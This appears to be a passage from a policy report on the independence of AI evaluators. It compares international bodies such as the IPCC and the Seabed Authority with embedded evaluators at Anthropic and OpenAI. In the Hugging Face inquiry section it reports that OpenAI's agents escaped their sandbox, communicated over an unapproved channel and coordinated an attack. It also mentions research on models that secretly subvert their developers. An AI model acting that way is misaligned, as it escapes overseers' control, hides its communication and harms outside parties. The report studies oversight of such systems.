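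The IPCC keeps individual declarations of interests confidential. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) asks the new UN panel to publish its members' interests and points out that other international bodies reveal more. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration in a searchable public database, and the World Health Organization (WHO) discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports.

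The WHO, like the IPCC, was criticised for secrecy in 2010. In June, the *British Medical Journal* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that some of the scientists behind the WHO's guidance on flu drugs had taken money from the manufacturers, and that the WHO had not disclosed this. Readers therefore could not take the payments into account when judging the guidance, though the payments did not prove it wrong.

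An AI verifier should probably publish its experts' declarations of interests, as the medicines agency does. The agency gets most of its income from drug companies' fees, so it has particular reason to be open. When declarations are public, a former colleague or a journalist can notice omissions that the few insiders who see a confidential declaration might miss. Publication alone does not stop a conflicted expert from taking part. The agency also restricts what experts with certain interests may do, and Tucker and colleagues want the AI panel to have a standing committee with rules on when members must step aside. Such rules would leave fewer candidates, since many AI specialists own shares in the companies they would examine.

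### Governments and the IPCC's summaries

Tucker and colleagues think the most serious problem for the IPCC's independence is how its summaries are approved, rather than how it is funded. Scientists write the long chapters, which governments accept as a whole. But government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line, and every government present must find every sentence acceptable.

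In Berlin in April 2014, governments negotiated the summary of a report on cutting emissions. They removed figures showing emissions by countries' income group, and most of a section on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, an economist who had led the work on that section, complained afterwards that the result was a summary by policymakers rather than for them. The deleted material stayed in the underlying chapters, which far fewer people read.

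This procedure can be reasonably defended because a government that has approved each sentence cannot easily dismiss the report later, and the authors can refuse any wording that contradicts their chapters. The InterAcademy Council asked the IPCC to collect governments' comments in writing before line-by-line approval, but did not ask it to abandon the procedure.

That defence is much weaker for verification. The IPCC wants governments to agree on a general picture, so their consent helps make the summary useful. If an AI verifier found that a company had skipped a promised test, the home state's consent would add nothing to the finding, and negotiating acceptable wording could remove it.

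Governments have found it easier to edit the IPCC's reports than to stop its work. The United States, for years one of the panel's largest donors, kept its scientists away from a meeting in China in February 2025 and announced in January 2026 that it was leaving. The IPCC carried on because it relies on published research, which no government can withhold. An AI verifier would find it harder to continue without the United States.

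### The Health Effects Institute and the Six Cities study

In the late 1970s, American vehicle makers and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) disagreed about the health effects of exhaust, and neither trusted the other's science. The agency and the industry chartered the Health Effects Institute together in 1980, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a review by Congress's auditors, counted 24 car and engine manufacturers among the institute's funders. The EPA's share of the funding for 2015 to 2020 was $25 million.

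The Health Effects Institute describes several safeguards meant to keep its funders from influencing its results. The head of the EPA and the main industry sponsors must agree on the board's members, but the board appoints two scientific committees without consulting them. The Research Committee chooses studies by open competition. A separate Review Committee examines every finished study, so the people who commissioned the work do not judge it. The institute publishes all results, whether or not they show harm, with the Review Committee's commentary.

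Its best-known test involved research it had not funded. In 1993, Harvard scientists reported on 8,111 adults they had followed for 14 to 16 years in six American cities. After adjusting for smoking and other differences, they found death rates 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The EPA relied partly on this Six Cities study when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data, but Harvard refused because it had promised the participants confidentiality.

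Harvard agreed to let the institute arrange an independent reanalysis. The institute chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, which first compared a random sample of the study's records with the original questionnaires and death certificates. The team found a programming error that had cut short the follow-up of some participants in two cities. Correcting it raised the 26% difference to 28%. The team then tried many other statistical models and added variables that the Harvard scientists had not used. The link with pollution remained, although it was stronger among people with less education.

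The team did the same with a larger study of about half a million people recruited by the American Cancer Society, and again broadly confirmed the original result. It also found that deaths were associated with sulphur dioxide gas, so the deaths were harder to blame on fine particles alone. The institute published both findings in July 2000.

Vehicle makers had helped pay for a report that removed one of the best arguments against stricter pollution limits. Industry-funded research can therefore reach an honest finding that the industry does not want. But the other half of the money came from a regulator whose rules the reanalysis supported, so the case shows only that the institute could resist the vehicle makers. Balanced funding probably also helped because favouring either side would have given the other cause to complain and stop paying.

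The same industry later funded science without such barriers. In 2007 Volkswagen, Daimler, BMW and the parts maker Bosch set up a research group on transport and health with no government co-funder. In 2014 the group paid an American laboratory to have monkeys breathe diesel exhaust, hoping to show that modern engines were clean. Volkswagen supplied a car whose software reduced its emissions during laboratory tests. The group closed in 2017 without ever publishing the study. The contrast suggests that the barriers in Boston mattered, though the companies and the period also differed.

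The reanalysis is also an imperfect model for an AI verifier because the institute was checking Harvard's work, and Harvard handed over its data. The institute relied on its funders for money but not for evidence, and it did not have to overcome a carmaker's legal resistance to check the carmaker's claims. When Volkswagen lied about its emissions, engineers at West Virginia University found the first strong evidence by driving ordinary cars on public roads, with a small grant from a non-profit group. They could rent or borrow the cars, but an AI evaluator cannot do the same with a model that a company uses only internally.

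Kalkar and colleagues draw a modest lesson from the Health Effects Institute (HEI), that some public money can supplement industry's if funders and reviewers stay apart. The institute now applies the model to oil and gas (*Energy Research Program*, 2025). HEI Energy names the EPA, ExxonMobil, ConocoPhillips, Halliburton and a private foundation as sponsors, and promises that none of them has a say in choosing or reviewing the research (*Sponsors*). Another finding as unwelcome to its sponsors as the one in 2000 would be better evidence of independence than this promise.

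### The International Seabed Authority

The Seabed Authority controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, which covers about half of the Earth's surface. It must also protect marine life from that mining. By June 2026 it had awarded 31 exploration contracts, most of them to states or state-owned bodies, but nobody had begun commercial mining.

Michael Lodge, a British lawyer, led the International Seabed Authority's secretariat from 2016 to 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *A gold rush in the deep sea raises questions about the authority* (2022) describes a promotional video for DeepGreen, a mining company seeking investors, in which Lodge stood on a ship and spoke of the need to mine the ocean floor. Former members of his staff thought this was a conflict of interest. Islands Business' *Leader of International Seabed Mining Agency admonished by diplomats* reports that diplomats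 on the governing council later complained that he was pushing them to speed up the start of mining.

When asked about the video, a lawyer for the Authority cited its mandate, which includes promoting research on the seabed as well as regulating activity there. The lawyer also said that the Authority is autonomous and that UN rules do not apply to it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Statements provided by attorney for International Seabed Authority* (2022). The secretariat has denied misconduct. Nobody has proved the more serious allegations in the press, such as bribery, and nobody seems to have investigated them independently. U4's *Managing conflicts of interest at the International Seabed Authority* (2026), a study by a Norwegian anti-corruption centre, says that no mechanism exists for such an investigation. The autonomy the lawyer described leaves the Authority outside the UN's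 ethics and investigation offices, and it has not created its own.

The study focuses more on the Authority's design than on Lodge. Dues from member states fund the Authority for now, though most members are behind on them, and mining revenue is supposed to fund it eventually. If mining never starts, its staff will have much less to do and no prospect of that income. An AI verifier funded by a charge on each model release would have a similar reason to let releases go ahead.

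The voting rules also favour contractors. To refuse a mining contract, the 36-member council needs a two-thirds majority overall and a majority in each of several groups of countries. One of these groups consists of the four largest investors in seabed mining, so two of them could block a refusal that every other member supported. The chemical weapons treaty uses a similar rule to favour inspection, since its council can stop a challenge inspection only by a large majority. The designers of an AI body should consider carefully what happens when its members cannot agree.

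Contractors are present at nearly every stage of the International Seabed Authority's work. The law of the sea bars members of its Legal and Technical Commission, which assesses applications, from having a financial interest in seabed mining, but some members have worked for contractors without any apparent consequence. In 2022 the president of the Authority's council was also the head officer of a contractor. In 2025 nine countries that held or sponsored contracts sat on all four of the Authority's main bodies. Because nobody enforces it, this strict rule has been less effective than the IPCC's confidential conflict-of-interest forms, which a committee has to read.

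U4's *Navigating private-sector contractor participation at the International Seabed Authority* (2026) describes how companies also attend the Authority's meetings as technical advisers in the delegations of the states that sponsor them. In 2025 the council moved some of its negotiations into closed sessions, where contractors in state delegations could stay but environmental groups could not. Contractors have supplied most of what the Authority knows about the sites they want to mine. The Authority still has no inspectors and relies almost entirely on contractors' own reports to tell whether they are complying.

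Here the two kinds of capture are hard to separate. Most contractors belong to states, and private ones need a state to sponsor them, so the governments meant to control the industry often share its interests. The same could happen with AI if governments bought large stakes in their national developers or came to depend on them for defence.

### After the Seabed Authority's 2024 election

In mid-2024 the member states replaced Lodge with Leticia Carvalho, a Brazilian oceanographer, by 79 votes to 34. Weeks later she told Hannah Northey of E&E News that she would help lead an investigation into Lodge's handling of the Authority and its relationship with contractors. She took office in January 2025.

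Since then the Authority has been firmer with at least one company. In March 2025 DeepGreen, renamed The Metals Company, announced that it would apply to the United States, which has never joined the law of the sea convention, for permission to mine in international waters. Carvalho replied that any unilateral mining would violate international law, and the Legal and Technical Commission began to examine whether contractors were breaking their obligations. A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026) attributes the inquiry largely to two of the company's subsidiaries. Both have since challenged the Authority's procedure before an international tribunal, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

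The institution around Carvalho has changed less. U4's study, published more than a year after she took office, found no sign of an independent investigation into the old allegations. In July 2026 the council was still discussing a policy to protect whistle-blowers. The convention requires a general review of the Authority every five years, but members have completed only one in thirty years. In 2025 they deferred the next one because several wanted to finish the mining rules first. The African Group and more than a dozen other countries wanted to start it in July 2026 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2026). Members put it off again, according to a statement by the environmental group WWF reported in blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026).

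WWF said the same meeting had given mining companies provisional observer status. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that civil society groups had warned during the debate that this would increase corporate capture. Ekolist.cz's *Greenpeace* reports another campaign group's view that the Authority rewarded The Metals Company by extending one subsidiary's exploration licence despite the dispute.

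These groups want to stop seabed mining, and there is clearer evidence for their case than observer status. U4 argued before the meeting that giving contractors a labelled seat could be more transparent than letting them sit in a state's delegation, if they had to give up their delegation places to get it. U4 cites WHO rules that treat a business association as part of the private sector even when it is formally a non-profit. An AI body could adopt the same rule from the start.

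The Metals Company showed that a company can look for a friendlier authority when an international one becomes difficult. An AI developer could do the same if its home state offered a separate approval that was easier to get and other countries accepted it.

### Shipping, where the owner hires the inspector

The International Maritime Organization, a UN agency, writes the safety and pollution rules for international shipping but does not inspect ships. The country where a ship is registered is responsible for enforcing the rules on it, and owners can register ships in countries with which they have no other connection. Members pay dues based mainly on the tonnage of their registered ships, so Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands are among the largest contributors.

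Private companies in Virginia run the Liberian and Marshallese ship registries. They earn money from the ships they attract, and their staff have also represented these countries at the International Maritime Organization (IMO) in London. *The New York Times* reported in 2021 that when Tony de Brum, the Marshall Islands' foreign minister, came to the IMO in 2015 to argue for limits on ships' emissions, he struggled to take his country's seat from the registry company. In 2017 InfluenceMap, a research group, found that 31% of the countries at a recent meeting of the IMO's environment committee had business representatives in their delegations. Some of these representatives surely brought useful knowledge, but an outsider could not easily tell when a delegate was speaking for a company.

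States can apply more direct pressure. In October 2025 the International Maritime Organization was close to adopting a charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions. The United States threatened supporters with visa restrictions, port fees and other penalties, and members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. Excluding company employees from the meeting would not have prevented this, because the threats came from a government.

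Many flag states leave ship inspections to classification societies, private organisations that certify ships as sound. The shipowner usually chooses and pays the society, an issuer-pays arrangement. In December 1999 the tanker *Erika* broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. Its owner had moved it to an Italian society, RINA, the year before, and RINA had let it keep sailing after surveying it a few weeks before the accident. In 2012 France's highest court upheld a ruling that RINA had been negligent.

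Certification still has value despite this conflict of interest. Insurers and cargo owners usually insist on a respected society. To limit shopping around, a dozen of the largest societies, which cover most of the world's cargo tonnage, have agreed that a society taking over a ship from another must make the owner carry out any overdue repairs the previous society ordered. An equivalent rule in AI would make a new evaluator responsible for following up its predecessor's unresolved findings.

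Ports provide another check. Since 1982, European maritime authorities have coordinated inspections of foreign ships in their harbours, and other regions have copied the system. Port inspectors can detain an unsafe ship even if its certificates are in order. The European system, which also includes Canada, publishes the performance of flags and classification societies, and inspects ships more often when their flag or society has a poor record. A lenient society therefore brings its clients more inspections. Port states have good reason to be strict because oil spilled by an unsafe ship could wash up on their beaches.

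Port inspection of ships may be the most useful of the five precedents for countries that have no frontier developers. These countries cannot enter a laboratory in California, but they can examine the models offered in their own market, compare results with their neighbours and publish the record of each evaluator that vouched for a model. The EU already has the power to do some of this. However, a country that buys access to a model over the internet usually cannot examine its inner workings the way a port inspector can examine a ship's engine room.

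### What went with independence

| | CERN | IPCC | Health Effects Institute | Seabed Authority | Maritime Organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Members, by national income | States, voluntarily; authors work unpaid | The EPA and vehicle makers | Members' dues; mining revenue later | Members, mainly by tonnage; owners pay for ship surveys |
| Who supplies staff | CERN, plus visiting scientists | Governments and observer groups nominate authors; elected scientists choose | A board that both funders accept | The secretariat; states nominate commission members | The secretariat; owners choose the ships' surveyors |
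| Who grants access | The members own the laboratory | Nobody needs to; the research is public | Whoever holds the data | Contractors, through their own reports | Owners and flag states; ports for visiting ships |
| Who controls publication | The scientists, under a duty to publish | Authors for chapters; governments for summaries | The institute, which publishes everything | The Authority, which treats much as confidential | Members; ports publish their own inspections |
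| Who can end its work | Members, by leaving | Members, by leaving or not paying | Either funder, by not paying | Members; contractors can seek a licence elsewhere | Members; owners can change flag or surveyor |

Whether the companies being judged took part in the judging is a better guide to which of these bodies stayed independent than who funded them. The Health Effects Institute took millions from vehicle makers, but they could not choose its reviewers, and it published findings they did not welcome. The Seabed Authority lived on dues from states, but contractors' employees have sat on the commission that assesses contractors, and the Authority attracted credible complaints that it was too close to mining companies. The laboratory experiments on auditors supported the same conclusion.

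Independent bodies also tended to have a duty to publish and a second check by people with different interests, such as the team on another detector at CERN, a separate review committee in Boston or a port inspector. Confidentiality is a less reliable sign of capture, since the IPCC keeps its authors' conflict-of-interest declarations secret and still produces reports that many of its member governments dislike.

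Five cases cannot show that any of these features caused the independence. The cases were chosen as illustrations, and a different five might have suggested other conclusions. Five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways, and five bodies can display at most five of them, so several explanations will always fit. The bodies also do different jobs. CERN may look independent simply because its discoveries don't lose any company money. And the most successful capture would leave no public evidence, such as a leaked video or a diplomat's complaint, so a body that looks independent may still have been captured.

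Changes within a single body are somewhat better evidence, because its task and members stay much the same. The Seabed Authority got a new leader in 2025, but it kept its voting rules, still relied on contractors' data and still had no investigator. It then became tougher on a company that had openly defied it, but its members postponed their own review twice. So far a new leader has not been enough, though two years is a short trial and a dispute with the United States has taken up much of it.

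## The record of private evaluators inside AI companies

Private evaluators now work inside AI companies at the companies' invitation. Their contracts therefore show how much a developer will let outsiders see and publish when it is free to refuse.

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei asked every frontier developer to give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that his company would follow (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Reuters reports that Amodei wanted evaluators to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and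 that OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

At the end of that month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord includes independent evaluation as one of its four safety measures. President Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and does not specify how the evaluations should work. A company could therefore satisfy it with much less than Amodei and Altman had promised.

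### What the agreements allow

In September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic admitted METR on 15 October. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

| | Who pays | Staff | Access | Publication | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic with METR | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies equipment and offices | Six METR employees | Internal tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | No approval needed; redactions in narrow categories | No end date reported |
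| Anthropic with Accenture | Not reported | Faculty's staff | Undecided in October | Undecided in October | Not reported |
| OpenAI with Apollo Research | Not reported | Six Apollo researchers | Agreed claims, models and periods; employees OpenAI approves | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence | After four months |
| OpenAI with METR | METR's donors | METR's staff | Records and saved copies of models from one large training run; a review of monitoring to follow | Reports planned | After the agreed assessments |
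| OpenAI with Transluce | Not reported | Transluce's staff | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Reports planned | Not reported |
| OpenAI with Goodfire | Not reported | Goodfire's researchers | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings public | Not reported |

METR got the best terms. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR's six employees as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks. The six do not normally see customer data, confidential exchanges with lawyers or the models' architecture. Anthropic fears that architectural details could leak, because evaluators may also work for its rivals, but it says it will generally try to share them when the risk justifies it.

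METR does not need approval to publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can remove only material in narrow, predefined categories. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says these include customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture. If METR thinks Anthropic has cut too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the removed material. This is close to the rule that Charnock and colleagues recommended for embedded assessments.

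Other evaluators have less freedom. METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier system, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. In the bottom tier, organisations such as SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish them. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while they learn how its models work and build a working relationship. This requirement is supposed to be temporary, but Anthropic decides when it ends, so new evaluators have a reason to avoid annoying the company.

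Faculty, one of the new evaluators, is owned by Accenture, which has other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a multi-year partnership under which about 30,000 Accenture professionals would receive training on Claude and a dedicated Accenture group would help companies use it. Arthur Andersen likewise had a second business relationship with Enron, as its consultant. Faculty's evaluators may have nothing to do with the partnership, and Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency are critical. But Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators, as Clubic describes them, rule out financial or operational dependence on the company, and a firm that profits from Claude's success meets them less clearly than a charity does.

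### OpenAI's narrower agreements

Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are examining four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information that is technically hard to provide or that would endanger security or intellectual property. OpenAI agreed not to withhold anything merely because it was unflattering.

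The redaction rule follows the same principle. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but an unfavourable finding is not in itself grounds for redaction. Apollo's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), adds that Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Readers could therefore see an alarming conclusion with very little of the evidence for it.

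A separate rule covers what employees say. Suppose an engineer told an Apollo researcher that someone had switched off a safety monitor for a weekend. Apollo could publish this if it could establish the fact independently, for instance from logs. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI to formally attest that the statement was true. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions, but could not report what the engineer had said.

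This attestation rule has a sensible purpose, because employees can be wrong and a rumour in an official report could do damage. Readers would also learn something from a refusal. However, OpenAI learns from each request what one of its employees has said, and probably which one, since it chooses the employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest candidates. If anyone else contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

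METR has more freedom but a narrower scope. OpenAI chose which training run METR would examine, its largest using reinforcement learning (a method of training a model by rewarding it for good results), but METR sets its own priorities in looking for misbehaviour there. Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to judge whether models behave as intended, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will study models' inner workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make improvements. Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's work to contract work, and it is hard to call it verification when the developer is the main audience for the results.

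Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors' access was very narrow. She said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Evaluators who read ordinary staff conversations can discover problems they would not have known to ask about. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved.

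OpenAI presented the November agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge of employee-like access. He thinks the company appears to be retreating from that pledge, though he hopes the pilot will lead to something better. The accord may have given OpenAI commitments that are easier to meet than Altman's pledge.

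### The dispute over publication

METR obtained its terms from Anthropic after a hard negotiation, if Reuters' sources are right. Two people familiar with the talks said Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as late as 5 October. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

Both companies dispute parts of this. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

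OpenAI had not always let evaluators disclose its redactions. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the cuts. The evaluators said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent, and Apollo's agreement is better on this point.

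Companies have reason to worry about their secrets. An evaluator who moves between competing developers could carry valuable information from one to the other, even by accident, and evaluators are targets for hackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March 2026 and probed its systems in May, when they tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. *How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026) describes a policy that sorts information into six levels, from public to internally siloed. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the work of the METR team embedded there.

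Some other precautions under discussion would reduce evaluators' independence more. One would have the developer's employees watch the evaluators work. Another would bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which would protect trade secrets but also tie the evaluator to a single developer.

Details of how a company trains a model may also be both valuable to a rival and essential for judging the risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. A contract that Reuters saw barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, so how much the evaluator could publish freely depended on how broadly the company defined "confidential".

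In September, evaluators set out their minimum conditions in a public letter: broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The question of retaliation arose within weeks. In early October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on teams focused on safety and making models follow human intentions. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

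Korbak said OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking, denied sharing the company's intellectual property, and called the stated reason a pretext. In a joint letter, the three researchers said the dismissals had made former colleagues more afraid to speak.

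OpenAI denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns. In a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* printed at length, the company said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It gave no details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

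Public evidence doesn't show who is right. Evaluators do need employees to keep some secrets, because a company whose staff leaked freely would soon stop admitting outsiders. Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but the two signed a new agreement six weeks later.

OpenAI's motive may matter less to its remaining employees than the fact that three colleagues lost their jobs, at least one of them reportedly over contact with an evaluator. Nobody outside the company knows what contact was allowed. A cautious engineer would probably tell Apollo less as a result, and the attestation rule gives her another reason to hold back. An evaluator's contract can guarantee interviews, but they are of little use if employees are afraid to speak frankly.

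### Who funds the evaluators

METR's funding rules are stricter than is usual in auditing. It accepts no compensation for risk assessments, and it says that it has taken no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers or at their direction. Its funding comes mainly from foundations and individuals. Donors committed about $71 million in the six months before August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, so its survival does not depend on any single developer's fee.

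Developers give METR a significant number of free tokens, the units companies use to measure model usage. METR uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A developer that fell out with METR could withdraw both the tokens and METR's access to unreleased models.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), by contrast, argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, as in established industries. Pensamiento and Valdés's experiment partly supports Apollo, since it found that leniency came from choosing the auditor rather than from paying. But Anthropic and OpenAI chose all the evaluators in the table, including the one that works without pay.

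Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and effort can do the most good and that has put increasing weight on risks from AI. METR's supporters include funds with close links to the movement. A donor who fears AI might prefer an evaluator that finds danger. That preference would be a strong opinion rather than a financial interest under the IPCC's policy, and it would bias reports against developers.

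The more serious allegation is financial. In September the writer Kevin Bass claimed that an Anthropic stake belonging to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, helps fund foundations that support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the claim without checking it. *Forbes* had estimated in November 2025 that a stake Moskovitz and his wife moved into a non-profit vehicle was worth $500 million. Moskovitz replied that his Anthropic shares are all in their foundation and bring him no personal benefit. But a foundation with Anthropic shares would have more to give away if the company prospered, so a conflict could exist without personal gain.

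But the link to METR is unproven. Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, the two Moskovitz-linked organisations in Bass's account, appears on METR's published list of supporters. The list is incomplete, though, and it includes pooled funds without their donors' names. METR could resolve much of the argument by publishing its large donors' holdings in AI companies, including those of donors who give through pooled funds.

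METR also receives support from the UK's AI Security Institute and has a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office. METR says the contract is a small part of its income. So a private evaluator that refuses developers' money can still have governments among its funders.

### Friends, former colleagues and job offers

METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its reports. In one such disclosure, which Gyges quotes, METR states that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some developers' staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and suspects that METR would have to withdraw under the same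 standard.

Some evaluators have also worked for AI developers. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* reports that Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and that the staff include several former employees of the leading developers. One of them, Joe Benton, had just joined from Anthropic when Amodei proposed METR as an embedded evaluator. Former employees know where a company's weak points are likely to be, and few other people do. They may also have friends at the company, which is how Kwak's cultural capture would begin.

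The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve evaluation organisations, has written a standard for independence. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) questions whether its members are independent of the industry or even of one another. For example, a METR board member and former executive was previously a founding adviser to Transluce. If the two organisations reached the same verdict on OpenAI, their agreement would be somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected organisations.

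*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard lets donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. It illustrates these gaps with a hypothetical evaluator who once co-founded the company he is examining and gave his shares to his sister, who still works there. Their father has invested in the company, and the father's charity funds the evaluator. Halfway through the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary.

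Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened, and better rules could close most of the gaps Bak-Coleman describes. A ban on negotiating for a job during an evaluation would be simple to write. It is harder to meet his remaining objection that the standard cannot stop the hope of future access from influencing a current report.

### The Hugging Face inquiry as a test

The inquiry into the July breach of Hugging Face shows these pressures in practice. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records, and METR took no fee. In late August, as summarised in Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, the two groups reported that OpenAI's agents had broken out of the closed-off system they were running in and exchanged messages through a channel nobody had approved. They then worked together for several days on the attack,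 which hundreds of them eventually joined.

An invited evaluator can therefore at least sometimes publish adverse findings. But OpenAI had already revealed in July that its agents were responsible, so it could no longer suppress the main fact. A finding that nobody outside the company suspected would be a harder test of this.

Reuters reports that the investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the visits, but if the team had kept to the original plan, it would have based its report on less complete transcripts.

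OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report and commented on the draft. In response, METR and Redwood edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, and said that it had lost nothing else important to its conclusions. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. They also acknowledged that their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting had been influenced by the worry that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident.

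That is a candid description of the pressure in the leniency calculation. The investigators may have acted purely in the public interest, since everyone would lose if developers stopped admitting evaluators. But readers cannot tell how much milder the report became, and a verifier whose access did not depend on developers' goodwill would not have had to soften its report to keep that access.

The inquiry also covered only what OpenAI had invited the investigators to study. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general said the breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. These are allegations, but a state that sues can ask a court to order the release of evidence about all 80 incidents.

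### An adverse finding with much of the evidence removed

Anthropic gave METR internal data and interviews with employees for about 11 weeks so that METR could estimate how fast the company was improving its models. In its November report, METR concluded that the pace had roughly doubled in a year and that AI itself was probably responsible for most of the increase. The estimate was uncertain, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

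The finding was awkward for a company whose chief executive was asking the industry to slow down. But Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors might have welcomed independent confirmation that its models were improving so quickly, so the report is weaker evidence of independence than its alarming conclusion suggests.

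Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, including its analysis of what might slow progress down. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote "We redacted a lot" and accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. He said Anthropic made them because the details were commercially sensitive and publishing them could show others how to go faster.

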